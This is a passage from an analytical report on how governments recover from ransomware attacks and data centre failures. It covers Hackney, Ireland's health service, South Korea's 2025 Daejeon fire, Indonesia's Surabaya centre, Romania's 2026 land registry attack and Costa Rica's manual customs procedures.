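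Residents could still wait months for their claims to be settled after the systems were restored. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Hackney (21 006 884)* concerns a self-employed man whose claim was already pending when the attack happened. The benefit systems returned at the end of May 2021. The council reassessed his housing benefit in September and his council tax reduction the following February, blaming the backlog for the delay. In another case, *London Borough of Hackney (20 010 923)* (2021), the ombudsman found that a year of underpaid benefits had caused a woman severe financial hardship. The council agreed to pay her £250 and to give her a date for the rest of the money.

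*It's more than just money* (Pattnaik, Nurse and colleagues, 2023) traced such chains of harm in eight ransomware attacks, including those on Hackney and the HSE. In Hackney, locked servers led to unpaid benefits, which left some residents unable to buy essentials. The paper drew on public reports, so it could show that one harm led to another but not how many people were affected.

Hackney Council spent £12.2 million on the aftermath in a single financial year (Horton, 2022, *Hackney Council spends £12.2 million in wake of ransomware attack*). In 2024 it was still paying £344,000 for agency staff, partly to deal with the backlog, and £413,000 for IT consultants (BBC, *Cyber attack costing six-figure sum, council says*). Disputes continued in 2025. Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall admits to causing ‘stress and confusion’ over council tax bills* (2025) describes a resident who had to prove what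 she had paid because the council had allocated payments to several different years after the attack. The council apparently took more than a year to accept her bank statements and its own receipts. It denied that any payments had been lost.

### Should a government pay?

The case for paying is that a key can help early in the recovery. PwC concluded that without the key the HSE would very probably have taken considerably longer to recover and lost some data permanently. A government that has lost its backups and has no paper records to rebuild from may have no other way to recover its data. If hospitals are affected, each week saved can matter to patients, and a ransom may seem small compared with the cost of the outage.

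The Irish figures weaken the case for paying a ransom to save money or time. The gang demanded almost $20 million. The HSE paid nothing and received the key anyway, but still spent €51 million in 2021 on recovering its systems and improving security. A ransom would mostly have added to that bill, since the HSE would still have had to investigate, clean and reconnect everything. The key arrived on day 6, and recovery took roughly another 124 days, until about day 130.

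Nobody can say how long the HSE would have needed without the key, so the number of days it saved is unknown. Comparing victims who paid with victims who refused would not easily answer the question either, because organisations with good backups seldom need to pay, and those that do pay tend to start in a worse position. They could take longer to recover on average even if every key helped. A fair comparison would need victims with similar damage and backups. Pattnaik and colleagues cite a statistical analysis of 453 ransomware investigations which found that the ransom paid was one of the factors linked to a victim's financial losses, but this finding does not show how paying affects recovery time.

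A government that pays for a key also takes a risk that the HSE did not, because it has to send the money before it can test the key, or at best after seeing a few sample files decrypted. The HSE got its key free and could test it before relying on it, as could Indonesia's government with the free key it received in 2024. The decryption program may be slow or unstable, and Mandiant thought it worth rewriting the one that Conti supplied.

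Paying a ransom also endangers others, because it finances further attacks and shows gangs which kinds of victim are profitable. A single refusal does little to change this. Conti earned nothing from Ireland but still attacked Costa Rica eleven months later. Refusal could deter gangs only if most governments were known to refuse, and each would still be tempted to make an exception in its own emergency. That is the main argument for a legal ban on payment, which would take the decision away from the body under pressure.

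### The proposed British ban

Britain already bars its government departments from paying ransoms. In January 2025 it began consulting on whether to extend the ban to the whole public sector and to operators of critical infrastructure such as energy and water, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's plans to tackle ransomware*. Leiu's *UK government moves to ban ransomware payments for public sector* reports that the government confirmed on 22 July 2025 that it would go ahead. The ban would cover schools, hospital trusts and local councils like Hackney. Private companies outside the ban could still pay but would have to notify the government first, according to TechInformed's *UK ransomware payment ban divides opinion*.

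The ban was not yet in force in February 2026, although some headlines have treated it as if it were. *The UK’s Ransomware Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, described the final form of the rules that month as still taking shape. The government was also still considering whether to give victims 72 hours to make a first report.

The UK government hopes that banning ransom payments will make attacks less profitable. Baker McKenzie's *UK government responds to ransomware proposals* warns that a ban may instead increase the risks it is meant to reduce. This could happen if gangs caused more damage to test whether ministers would hold out, or concentrated on companies that can still pay. A ban gives gangs a reason to avoid British councils if they choose victims for their ability to pay. But a gang that attacks any network it can get into may learn that a council is not allowed to pay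 only after locking its systems.

A ban on ransom payments would also prevent a public body from buying a key as a last resort if its backups were like the HSE's, which were partly encrypted and only occasionally copied to tape. It would have to rebuild what it could and accept the loss of the rest, unless the attackers gave it a key for free.

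## What happens when one data centre holds most government systems?

On 26 September 2025 a battery caught fire in a South Korean government data centre, and 709 systems stopped. The government needed 95 days to restore them all, even though it had no intruder to trace or ransom to consider.

The centre, in Daejeon, belongs to the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which runs computers for ministries and local governments. NIRS had about 1,600 systems at three sites, according to *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025). Daejeon held somewhat less than half of these, and under 5% of the roughly 15,000 systems in the whole public sector. But its systems included Government24, the portal where Koreans obtain official documents, and the mobile identity card.

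### One room burned and the whole building stopped

The fire began while workers were moving a set of lithium-ion batteries from the fifth floor to the basement, because NIRS was separating its batteries from its servers to make the building safer. The batteries, which keep computers running through a power cut, were a year past their recommended ten-year life, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*.

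State auditors later blamed both the contractors and NIRS (김, 2026, *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*). Two unlicensed subcontractors had cut the power to only one of eight battery racks before dismantling them. NIRS had refused a fire inspection in 2024, saying the computer rooms were a secure area. During the fire, its staff asked firefighters to hold back on water to protect the machines, and firefighters began spraying water about three hours after the first flames. The auditors estimated the loss at 351 billion won (about $250 million). Most of that was lost files and wasted time, and less than a third was damage to the building and equipment.

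The fire gutted one of nine computer rooms, Room 7-1, and destroyed the 96 systems in it. Staff shut down all the other systems by the next morning to protect them from the heat, so about 86% of the systems that stopped had not burned.

These systems stopped together and were slow to restart because they shared a building. Staff had cut the power without the normal shutdown steps, which made restarting slower, according to The Asia Business Daily's *87 Administrative Systems Restored... "Recovery Delayed Due to Parts Replacement"*. Another room on the fifth floor had no power until 11 October, and crews were still cleaning dust from storage machines in a third room on 17 October. An intact system could also be useless until a damaged one was restored, because many systems on the fifth floor worked together with others on the fourth, as the interior minister explained in The Asia Business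 Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025).

The outage also affected organisations that kept nothing in Daejeon. Banks could not open some accounts by phone because they check customers' identity through government systems, according to The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center*. One person postponed a moving contract because they had no residence certificate. Financial News (2025) reported that officials wrote travel and attendance records by hand, and used private messaging apps because government email was down.

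### Ninety-five days

The government published a running count of restored systems. The table combines the figures in The Asia Business Daily for 8 October with those in its *NIRS Fire*, *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*, *NIRS Fire Disruption* and *All Top-Priority Systems Fully Restored*. Grade 1 is the most important of the four grades NIRS assigned before the fire.

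| Date in 2025 | Day | Systems restored | Share | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | 12 | 167 of 647 | 25.8% | 61% | – | – | – |
| 9 October | 13 | 193 of 709 | 27.2% | 63% | – | – | – |
| 15 October | 19 | 309 of 709 | 43.6% | 78% | 54% | 47% | 35% |
| 21 October | 25 | 424 of 709 | 59.8% | 80% | 71% | 64% | 52% |
| 31 October | 35 | 631 of 709 | 89.0% | 100% | 93% | 89% | 87% |
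| 30 December | 95 | 709 of 709 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On 9 October, the government raised the number of affected systems from 647 to 709 (The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*). The 167 systems restored by the previous day were 23.6% of the new total, so the first row slightly overstates the recovery. The overnight jump from 167 to 193 probably overstates it too, since some of the newly counted systems may already have been working. For almost two weeks, the government did not have a correct list of what had stopped, much like Ireland's health service in 2021.

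From 9 to 31 October, staff restored systems at a steady pace of about 20 a day. The pace may have been steady because it was limited mainly by the size of the recovery team, which was about 700 people early on. Money may also have been a limit, since the cabinet did not approve the first emergency funds, mostly for new servers and storage, until 21 October.

Officials badly underestimated how long it would take to restore the 96 burned systems. On 28 September they expected it to take two weeks, and the next day they expected a month. They planned to rebuild all 96 at the Daegu site but moved only 16 there. Repairs in Daejeon finished on 14 November, day 49, and the last of the systems sent to Daegu took another six and a half weeks. The final three were tools for officials working away from their desks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days...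 Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. For most of the public, the outage had ended well before day 95.

### Did ranking systems in advance help?

Under the old grading, a system was grade 1 if it scored above 90 points for its effect on users and the importance of its service. After the recount, there were 40 systems in grade 1, 68 in grade 2, 261 in grade 3 and 340 in grade 4. The government said it would restore grades 1 and 2 first.

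Restoration largely followed the systems' grades. Three days after the fire, 20 of the 36 grade 1 systems then listed (56%) were working, compared with 11% of all systems. On 15 October, the share of grade 1 systems restored was still more than twice that of grade 4 systems.

Recovery then followed the priority order less closely. Between 15 and 21 October, staff restored 58 more grade 4 systems but only one in grade 1. The remaining grade 1 systems had probably burned or depended on others that had, so priority alone could not bring them back. One of the last to return was Safety Stepping Stone, which gives the public live information about disasters and was unavailable for 34 days.

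The ranking also relied partly on user numbers, which are a poor guide to urgency. Some systems that matter greatly to people's lives received low grades because they had few users, and so came back late, according to 한 (2026), in *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편*. Few people need to book a cremation in any given week, but those who do cannot wait long, and the national booking system was not fully working again until about 21 October.

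### Why no other site took over

*NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025) reports that only 28 of the 647 systems first counted, or 4.3%, had a second server ready elsewhere, according to NIRS figures obtained by a member of parliament. Another 19 had a live copy of their data but no second server to run it on. None of the 96 burned systems had a second server.

The state auditors' count is slightly higher, probably because it combines both kinds of disaster recovery and uses the later total. The auditors found that 54 of 709 systems had some form of disaster recovery, but only seven used it in the recovery. A planner who had counted these arrangements before the fire would have overestimated the number of useful ones almost eightfold.

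NIRS had a building for a backup centre in Gongju, about 50 kilometres from Daejeon. Builders finished it in May 2023, more than a decade after the project began. The government set aside 25.1 billion won to equip it in 2024 but did not spend the money, then allocated only 1.6 billion for 2025. Lee describes the centre as dormant, but NIRS said it was sending remote backups there, and 352 systems had such backups. Both accounts could be true if Gongju stored copies but had no servers that could run services from them.

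NIRS had not decided how its most important systems should recover. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a review by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), reports that NIRS did not run any service from two sites at once. In March 2024 an agency asked for disaster recovery for a grade 1 system, and NIRS refused the next month because it had not yet set its policy for that grade.

Earlier warnings had led mostly to paperwork. After a national outage in November 2023, a new law required government bodies to grade their systems and write outage plans, according to *전자정부법 시행령 일부개정령안*, a draft decree from the Interior Ministry (행정안전부). These requirements did not in themselves give any system a second site to run from.

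### The staff drive that had no backup

The fire permanently destroyed G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' work files. About 191,000 officials in 74 agencies lost what they had saved there. Jennings-Trace (2025), in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, puts the loss at over 850 terabytes.

NIRS had not backed up G-Drive because the drive was large and its storage slow. G-Drive held 850 terabytes, or about 4.5 gigabytes per official, which is less than a cheap memory stick holds. Copying everything would have cost money and taken time, but it was possible, and agencies could at least have copied the files they most needed.

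At the end of October, the head of NIRS said the fire had caused no significant data loss apart from G-Drive and some data from the day of the fire. The auditors later found that a large dataset belonging to the National Fire Agency had also been lost, for the same reason. They also found that 237 systems kept their original data and backups in the same computer room. Such a backup helps if a disk fails, but one fire can destroy both copies.

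### What South Korea has changed since

In August 2026 the government finished regrading all 15,033 public systems by their effect on people's lives. The grades now come with recovery time objectives (한, 2026, *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*). The AI committee recommended the methods in the last column.

| Grade | Systems | Recovery time objective | Second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 73 | Within 1 hour | Two sites run the service at the same time |
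| A2 | 157 | 3–12 hours | A smaller standby system takes over |
| A3 | 671 | 1–5 days | Live copy of the data, with servers added later |
| A4 | 14,132 | Within 3 weeks | Backup stored at another site |

Grade A1 includes the police emergency line, the resident register and customs clearance. A committee reviewed the grades that agencies requested and raised or lowered them. Without such a review, an agency can win money by calling everything vital. Reserving the top grade for 0.5% of systems also makes the one-hour objective cheaper to meet, but no easier. Under the old grading system, the last grade 1 services needed 35 days.

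Ten of the first 13 systems to get a live second copy will run in both Daejeon and Gongju, while the other three move to private cloud companies (한, 2026, *재난에도 행정서비스 '무중단'…행안부, 공공 DR 구축 시동*). Distance makes it harder to keep the copies identical, because a system has to wait for the other site to confirm each change. A signal takes about half a millisecond to cover 50 kilometres of cable and return, so a transaction with hundreds of changes slows noticeably. Placing the sites closer together reduces the delay but increases the chance that one earthquake or power failure hits both.

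The government planned to finish these 13 systems by mid-2027. It also intends to copy the data of another 121 Daejeon systems to Gongju by then, add servers for them by 2028 and close the Daejeon centre by 2030. It now requires agencies with disaster recovery to run a live recovery drill at least once a year. The drills are modelled on those of the state nuclear power company, which cuts power to its headquarters without warning to test whether its second site takes over.

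None of the new arrangements has yet faced a real outage, and many exist only as plans. In October 2026, 20 of the police's 25 important systems still had no disaster recovery, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] '국정자원 화재 잊었나'...경찰 25개 정보시스템 중 20개 재해복구 미구축*. Some of them, including one used against telephone fraud, had no fixed target date and depended on the police securing the budget.

### Indonesia's temporary data centre

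Indonesia had the same problem fifteen months earlier, caused by an attack instead of a fire. On 20 June 2024, ransomware encrypted the temporary national data centre in Surabaya, where ministries and local governments kept systems while the state built a permanent centre. The attackers, who called themselves Brain Cipher, demanded $8 million, which the government refused to pay. Officials first counted 210 affected institutions, and later counts reached 282.

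A second site existed here too, on the island of Batam. Hinsa Siburian, who headed the national cyber agency, told parliament that only about 2% of the data in Surabaya had a backup. Budi Arie Setiadi, the communications minister, said the centre had offered backup capacity but let each agency decide whether to use it, and that many had declined because their budgets were tight. An agency that declined saved money immediately and would suffer for it only if the centre failed. President Joko Widodo ordered an audit, and the government said it would make backups compulsory.

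How quickly an agency recovered depended heavily on whether it could run its systems elsewhere. Queues formed at airports when the immigration systems stopped, but the immigration service moved to a commercial cloud and was largely working again within days. Agencies without copies of their data waited weeks.

On 3 July the attackers published a decryption key for free, with an apology. Officials said it opened a sample of files. Reuters reported on 12 July that the government had recovered data for 30 services run by 12 ministries through decryption, but that it was unclear whether the government had used the attackers' key. The key may therefore have substituted for the missing backups, as a different key partly did in Ireland, but public sources do not establish how much it contributed.

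### Fewer sites or more?

Governments have good reason to put their systems in one place, because most agencies are bad at running computers. Most of Costa Rica's institutions had no cybersecurity specialists in 2022, and South Korean agencies that kept their own server rooms have not done well either. A month after the Daejeon fire, internal auditors at the Korea Environment Corporation found 17 server racks running off household power strips, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 국정자원 불난 뒤에도…환경공단 서버 17곳 '가정용 멀티탭' 꽂아 썼다*. The AI committee found that 69.5% of the public facilities running grade 1 and 2 systems had no separate battery room in June 2025.

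A central site can afford guards, specialists and better equipment, but a single failure there can take down every agency's systems at once. Suppose that 100 agencies each run a server room with a 5% chance each year of a month-long outage. On average, five agencies a year have such an outage. If they all move to one centre with a yearly risk of only 1%, the average falls to one agency a year (100 × 1%).

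The shared centre fails in one year out of 100, and when it does, all 100 agencies lose their systems at once. If each agency had its own server room, each equally likely to fail, even 15 agencies would almost never lose their systems in the same year, provided that the rooms fail independently.

The better choice depends on how harm grows with the number of agencies affected. If ten outages at once are ten times as bad as one, the single centre is clearly better. But agencies rely on one another. If a bank cannot check a customer's identity card, for example, it may be able to accept another official document, but only if the office that issues it still works. If harm grows with the square of the number of agencies out, the separate rooms cause about 30 units of harm in an average year, even if all of that year's outages overlap, while the single centre causes 100 (1% × 100²).

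Agencies buy the same software and make the same mistakes, so one gang can break into many of them. This weakens the case for hosting their systems separately. Still, Conti had to attack Costa Rica's institutions one at a time and seriously harmed only nine, while the attackers in Surabaya stopped more than 200 institutions through one data centre.

Centralising does not guarantee a safer site either. The Daejeon centre occupied a rented research building that had run short of power and space. NIRS had about 300 officials and around 1,000 contract workers across Daejeon and its other sites, and struggled to recruit skilled staff. The 1% in the example depends on careful safety management, so it can't be assumed for a centre that turns away fire inspectors.

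The South Korean and Indonesian cases suggest that the number of sites matters less than whether a second site can take over. If two centres each have a 1% yearly risk of failure, fail independently and can run each other's services, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 in 10,000. Both countries had a second site, but few of their systems could run there. South Korea's other two sites kept their own services going, so dividing the systems limited the damage even without a takeover.

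It is harder to keep a copy of a system safe from ransomware than from fire, because distance does not stop an intruder and a live twin copies any damage to the original. South Korea's new twins therefore protect much better against another fire than against a ransomware attack like Indonesia's. The AI committee also wants Gongju to store backups as a last resort, but these will help after an attack only if they are kept offline.

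Private clouds raise the same issue. South Korea plans to keep secret data in public centres and move most of the rest to commercial ones, as 한 (2026) reports in *2030년 국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄…정부시스템 재배치 설계 착수*. Commercial operators probably run their buildings better than NIRS ran Daejeon, partly because the state tightened their safety rules after a fire at a private data centre in 2022. But if most agencies choose the same company, and it manages its sites through shared accounts, the government will still have a single point of failure.

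## What happens when a national register is wiped or frozen?

A hospital that loses its records can still examine a patient, and a tax office can accept a payment on paper and enter it later. A land registry has no good paper fallback, because a buyer needs it to confirm that nobody else has a claim to the parcel. A clerk who writes down a sale in one town cannot see whether a clerk in another town has just recorded a sale of the same parcel to someone else, so sales stop during a lockout.

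The legal effect of a land registry entry varies by country. In Slovakia, someone who buys land under a contract becomes its owner only when the registry enters the transfer. In Romania, the entry makes the buyer's right enforceable against third parties, according to *The cyberattack on ANCPI*, by Ispas, Ionescu and Bănică, three lawyers at a Romanian firm. In either country, a buyer whose entry vanishes may struggle to prove ownership if the seller sells the land again.

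Romanian notaries must obtain an extract from the land register before they authenticate a transfer, and commit an administrative offence if they do not. When the registry went offline on 14 July 2026, this rule stopped sales, gifts and mortgages, along with inheritance certificates for registered property. People could still sign leases, powers of attorney and most preliminary agreements, in which they promise to complete a sale later.

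### How the attacker got in

The intruder entered the network of ANCPI, the agency that runs Romania's land registry, on the afternoon of Friday 10 July. Staff noticed early on Tuesday 14 July, more than 86 hours later. These times come from an interim analysis by DNSC, the national cyber security directorate, as reported in *Government "cosmeticizes" the IT disaster at the Cadastre* (Iorgoveanu, 2026), a newspaper article that strongly criticises the government.

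The intruder got in through an internet-facing login application with known flaws, which served the agency's payment platform, ePay. From there, the intruder reached the console that controls the agency's virtual machines, the software-based computers that share its physical servers. *The ANCPI attack*, a summary of the same analysis by the consultant Hulea, reports that the intruder deleted about 100 of 1,083 virtual machines, ran ransomware on several physical servers and copied a server belonging to the identity system. DNSC had no tool to decrypt the files, so the agency depended on its backups to restore what it had lost.

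The Record's *Romania races to restore land registry after cyberattack disrupts property market* quotes DNSC's director, Dan Cîmpean, as saying, "It wasn't a very complex attack." He said the attacker had used leaked passwords and flaws that the authorities had recently warned organisations to fix. The land registry agency had also reused administrators' passwords on several devices and did not require a second proof of identity for its most powerful accounts.

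### Did the property records survive?

The Romanian government said on 27 July that the attack had not affected the central database of properties and rights, and that it had no evidence the attackers had accessed it, in a press release carried by the national news agency (Agerpres, *Comunicat de presă*, 2026). But the Israeli security company KELA and other researchers reported that the attacker had deleted the land registry database after failing to extort money, according to bne IntelliNews' *Cyberattack cripples Romania's land registry, freezing property market before VAT deadline* (2026).

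The official account is better supported. DNSC had access to the affected machines, and even Iorgoveanu accepts that the government may be right about the database itself, which ran on dedicated Oracle equipment. The researchers may have mistaken the deletion of virtual machines and backup files for the deletion of the property records. DNSC did classify the attack as extortion, using both encryption and stolen data. But neither summary of its analysis mentions a failed negotiation, so that claim remains unconfirmed.

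The government's assurance still has limits. The government said the records' integrity was confirmed "at this moment", before technicians had fully restarted the database. One of the agency's firewalls also kept its logs for only seven minutes, so the lack of evidence that someone opened the database is less reassuring than it would be at an agency with better records of its own network.

Some of the backups survived. ANCPI said the attacker failed to wipe them all because the agency stored them at several locations, according to Help Net Security's *Romania's land registry hit by cyber attack, data allegedly for sale* (2026). This implies that the attacker wiped some, which fits DNSC's finding that backup files were deleted. bne IntelliNews describes the surviving copies as offline, but a copy stored at another location can still be online.

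The agency's assurances about other data were wrong, which is a good reason to want independent evidence about the property records as well. On 15 July it said that nobody had compromised the data it managed. DNSC's analysis, dated 22 July, estimated that the intruder had taken about two million records of ePay users, with names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. Five days later, the government was still saying that the investigation would establish whether the attack had affected users' data. *ANCPI invocă „riscuri suplimentare de securitate”. La ce se referă* (Filip, 2026) describes how, at the end of August, ANCPI would neither confirm nor deny a report by the news site HotNews that data on its staff and users was on the dark web.

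### Four weeks of moving dates

ANCPI first expected to be offline for less than a week.

| Date of announcement | Expected return of e-Terra, the main application |
|---|---|
| 15 July | After the end of that week |
| 20 July | No date; move to the government's cloud to finish on 22 July, followed by checks |
| 27 July | No date; rebuilding still under way |
| 3 August | No date; another round of tests had found faults |
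| 11 August | That afternoon |

By the time of the second announcement, which appears in *ANCPI* (Rob, 2026), the agency had decided to move its applications to the government's cloud instead of restarting them on its old servers. Several teams therefore had to rebuild connected parts of the system in a strict order. They worked around the clock and expected to finish on 26 July, but stopped at 3 a.m. as a precaution and resumed later that morning.

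Testing took up much of the rest of the time. Three state bodies checked the application's security, functions and performance before the public could use it. ANCPI then had to fix each fault and have it retested, according to the government's 3 August release (Agerpres, *Comunicat de presă*, 2026). To save time, the government chose to restart the existing version of e-Terra and update it later. Iorgoveanu objects that moving vulnerable software to a new data centre also moves the vulnerability. The testing partly addresses this objection, but the government kept the findings confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much risk remained.

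E-Terra restarted at 3 p.m. on 11 August, and surveyors, court experts and bailiffs regained access the next morning. The other public platforms stayed offline longer. The government said it would replace ePay's payment module with new software.

The backlog was already about 94,000 requests when the attack came. Local offices registered another 165,146 between 11 and 14 August, and by 17 August they had resolved about 100,000, according to Zamfir. That left roughly 159,000 unresolved, assuming the new registrations did not include any of the earlier 94,000. Many of the waiting requests were probably quick to handle, since about half of those registered on 14 August were only for an extract.

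### Tax deadlines and places in the queue

The attack came 17 days before a tax deadline. People who had signed a preliminary agreement for a new home by the end of July 2025 could pay value-added tax (VAT) at 9% if they completed the purchase by 31 July 2026. After that, they would owe 21%. For a home priced at 600,000 lei before tax, the most expensive that qualified, missing the deadline would have cost the buyer an extra 72,000 lei.

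The housing market had just begun to recover when the cadastre was blocked. Apartment sales had fallen 16.6% year on year in the first quarter, then risen for three months in a row, according to Agerpres' *Cadastre blockage comes at a time of recovery of the residential market* (2026). The sponsors of an emergency bill said thousands of buyers risked losing the lower rate. Nobody has shown how many sales fell through and how many were only delayed.

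Parliament moved the deadline to 30 September. Agerpres' *President Dan promulgates laws on fuel market crisis, reduced VAT on housing* (2026) reports that President Nicușor Dan signed the law on 4 August. The old deadline had passed four days earlier, so the bill included refunds for anyone who had paid the higher rate in between. e-Terra returned on 11 August, which gave buyers 50 days to complete their purchases, far more than the 17 they had lost.

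ANCPI extended each of its own extracts that was valid on 14 July by the number of days the system was down, so one with five days left still had five days left at the restart. This method works however long an outage lasts. Parliament, by contrast, had to choose a date before anyone knew when the registry would return, and would have had to legislate again if the outage had continued into late September.

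The agency also had to protect each applicant's rank, or place in the queue, because an earlier claim to a property takes priority over a later one. During the outage, local offices stamped applications received at the counter or by post with the exact date and time. They then entered these in the electronic register in their original order, according to the government's release of 11 August, Agerpres' *Comunicat de presă* (2026). Notaries' deeds that predated the attack but had not reached the register also kept their rank.

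These measures answered questions that Ispas and colleagues had described as unresolved, about unregistered deeds, pending applications and extracts that might expire. But some rested on weaker authority than the tax law. ANCPI extended the processing deadlines for the 94,000 pending requests by an internal decision, which a court could set aside more easily than an act of parliament.

Private contracts caused separate problems. If a seller refuses without good reason to complete a promised sale, the buyer can ask a court for a judgment that replaces the contract. Here the seller had not refused, so the buyer could not use this remedy. Ispas and colleagues thought the outage probably counted as force majeure, an event outside the parties' control that excuses a delay. They still advised people to agree new dates in writing, and to notify the other party promptly if they could not complete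 on time.

Other agencies that relied on land records had to improvise. The rural investment agency postponed funding rounds for young farmers and small farms until September. It let applicants for green energy grants enter zero for land data, attach a sworn statement, and submit the official documents later. A sworn statement works for a grant because the agency can check it before paying, but it would be much riskier for a sale, where the buyer may not get the money back.

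### Ukraine and Slovakia

In December 2024, an attack on the Ukrainian justice ministry's registers stopped online services for recording marriages, births, cars and changes of residence. The ministry suspended all of its registers for security reasons, so part of the outage was deliberate, as in Costa Rica and Ireland. Dysa reports in *Ukraine says Russian cyberattack hits state registries but no data lost* that Ukraine's security service mainly suspected a group linked to Russian military intelligence. The attackers had prepared for several months, far longer than the few days the intruder spent inside Romania's network.

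Olha Stefanishyna, Ukraine's justice minister, said that all the data would be restored and that restoring basic services could take up to two weeks. The whole outage lasted about a month. Her promise suggests the ministry believed it had usable copies. Ukraine had moved some state data to foreign clouds after Russia's 2022 invasion, but it is unclear from her promise whether that data included copies of these registers.

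A cyberattack in January 2025 put Slovakia's land registry out of service for weeks and disrupted public bodies and companies that depended on its data. The Slovak agriculture minister called it the largest cyberattack in the country's history, according to *Cyberattacks are increasing in scale and becoming more destructive*, a report by Lithuania's security service, VSD. The report does not describe the surviving copies or how the registry was restored, so it does not show whether Slovakia's backups made a difference.

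None of the three was clearly the fastest. Romania and Ukraine each needed about a month, and both took longer than they had first suggested. Romania's recovery is the best documented. Its main database apparently stayed intact, and it had a clear rule for keeping claims in order. Backups helped the agency rebuild deleted servers, but the property database probably survived because the intruder never reached the equipment that held it. Romania still needed 28 days to build a safe system around that database.

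### Rebuilding a register from its copies

If the database itself is lost, technicians start with the newest backup they can trust. They then repeat the changes recorded in the transaction log, where database software lists every change in order. This can bring the register forward to any chosen moment. If the log is stored safely elsewhere and updated continuously, they may lose only minutes of work.

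The log also contains any changes an intruder made, so technicians must either stop just before the intruder arrived, which discards genuine work, or continue and check each later change. In Romania, stopping on the Friday afternoon when the intruder entered would have lost little more than one full working day's work, because the next two days were a weekend. If an intruder has been inside for months, as may have happened in Ukraine, technicians must discard or check months of changes.

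Documents held outside the registry can fill the remaining gap. Ispas and colleagues explain that Romanian notaries keep the only original of each deed on paper and send the registry a duplicate. Banks hold mortgage contracts, and courts hold their judgments. A deed shows what the parties agreed but not when the application reached the registry, so the registry also needs copies of its receipts in a safe place.

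Paper records are practical for recovering a few days of entries, but rebuilding a whole register from them is very slow. If a country had ten million entries and 1,000 trained clerks, each able to find, read and enter 50 old deeds a day, the work would take 200 working days. During that time, new sales would also have to wait or be recorded separately.

Romania's outage tested only the last part of this process, entering the paperwork received while the system was down. The government says the database survived, so the case doesn't show how well a national land register can be rebuilt from logs and deeds.

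### One parcel, two buyers

An invented example shows why the order of applications matters. Ana owns a parcel and dishonestly sells it to both Boris and Carmen. Carmen's notary relies on an extract from the previous week, which still names Ana as the owner.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, midnight | The registry makes its last good copy, with Ana as owner |
| Monday, 10:00 | Boris's notary applies to register his purchase |
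| Monday, 15:00 | Carmen's notary applies to register hers |
| Wednesday, noon | An attack destroys the live register |

Under a rule that gives priority to the first application, the registry would have entered Boris and refused Carmen. After the attack, technicians restore Sunday's copy, which names Ana as the owner and contains neither application.

If the transaction log survived, technicians can reapply Monday's changes and restore Boris as the owner. If the log is gone but his notary has a receipt stamped 10:00, the registry can still put him first. If only the two deeds survive, a court may have to decide, because both are genuine and neither shows who applied first. Carmen may also have borrowed against the parcel, and her bank could then lose its security.

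The worst mistake would be to process applications in the order they arrive after the registry reopens. Carmen would become the owner if her notary happened to resubmit first. Ana could sell the parcel a third time, because a new extract would again name her as the owner.

The registry can prevent this by entering all outstanding deeds before it issues any new extracts. Romania similarly reserved the first day of operation for documents from the outage and accepted no requests for extracts. One day may not have been enough to clear the many applications that had built up. Keeping the original times of receipt helps the registry rank late entries correctly, but it does not protect a new buyer who has already paid, relying on an incomplete extract.

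### Proving that the entries are right

The easiest checks are for contradictions. The ownership shares in a parcel must add up to one, every mortgage must belong to an existing parcel, and each seller must have been the registered owner at the time of the sale. A computer can check every entry this way, but a careful forger will make changes that pass.

Comparing a random sample of entries with notaries' originals can reveal widespread damage. If staff check 3,000 of ten million entries and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one entry in 1,000 is wrong. That still allows for almost 10,000 wrong entries. If an intruder had altered just 100, the sample would have about a 3% chance of including any of them.

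To find a few forged entries, staff need to compare the whole restored register with an older copy that the intruder could not have reached. For every difference, they look for a genuine application and deed. This is feasible because most entries don't change in any given month. The registry can also store a digital fingerprint of each backup somewhere else. This short code is calculated from the data and will almost certainly differ if anyone alters even one entry. A matching fingerprint shows that the backup has not changed since it was made, but not that its original entries were correct.

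Owners can catch some of the remaining errors if the registry sends them their restored entries and gives them time to object. Some owners will have moved or died, so the lack of an objection is weak evidence that an entry is right.

Romania's government announced that its property records were intact but did not describe a comparison of this kind. The tests it reported on 3 August covered the application's security, functions and performance, and an application can pass all of those tests and still display the wrong owner for a property.

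## How did governments keep trade, taxes and wages moving?

Customs, tax and payroll offices can work without their computers for a while because they can fix most mistakes later. A customs officer can release a container against a signed form and correct the duty afterwards. Costa Rica's Finance Ministry had to handle all three areas by hand from 18 April 2022. Its technology director said this was because the ministry had alternate sites but could not switch to another system immediately.

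### Customs by email

The customs service replaced TICA, its import and export platform, with procedures set out in a series of circulars. The Dirección General de Aduanas' *COMUNICADO-DGA-014-2022* (2022), one of the most detailed, told exporters on 20 April to prepare each declaration on their own computers, sign it digitally and email it to the customs office, with a copy to the company running the port or airport. If a customs office lost its email or internet connection, the trader could bring three printed copies signed by hand. Lorry drivers leaving for other Central American countries also had to carry printed forms.

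Exporters had to number their own declarations, combining the customs office's code, their own code and a running count. This meant that two traders could never use the same number, and a gap in one trader's count would reveal a missing document. But a trader who shipped goods without sending any declaration would leave no gap in the count.

The circular also protected importers from losing their goods. Importers normally have 20 working days after unloading to tell customs what they want done with a shipment, after which it counts as abandoned. Customs suspended this time limit from 18 April and promised to adjust the deadlines once its systems returned.

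The rules changed quickly. The circular of 20 April cancelled one from the day before and rewrote part of another. The law firm BLP advised traders to keep all their paperwork from the outage, so that nobody could later accuse them of breaking the rules.

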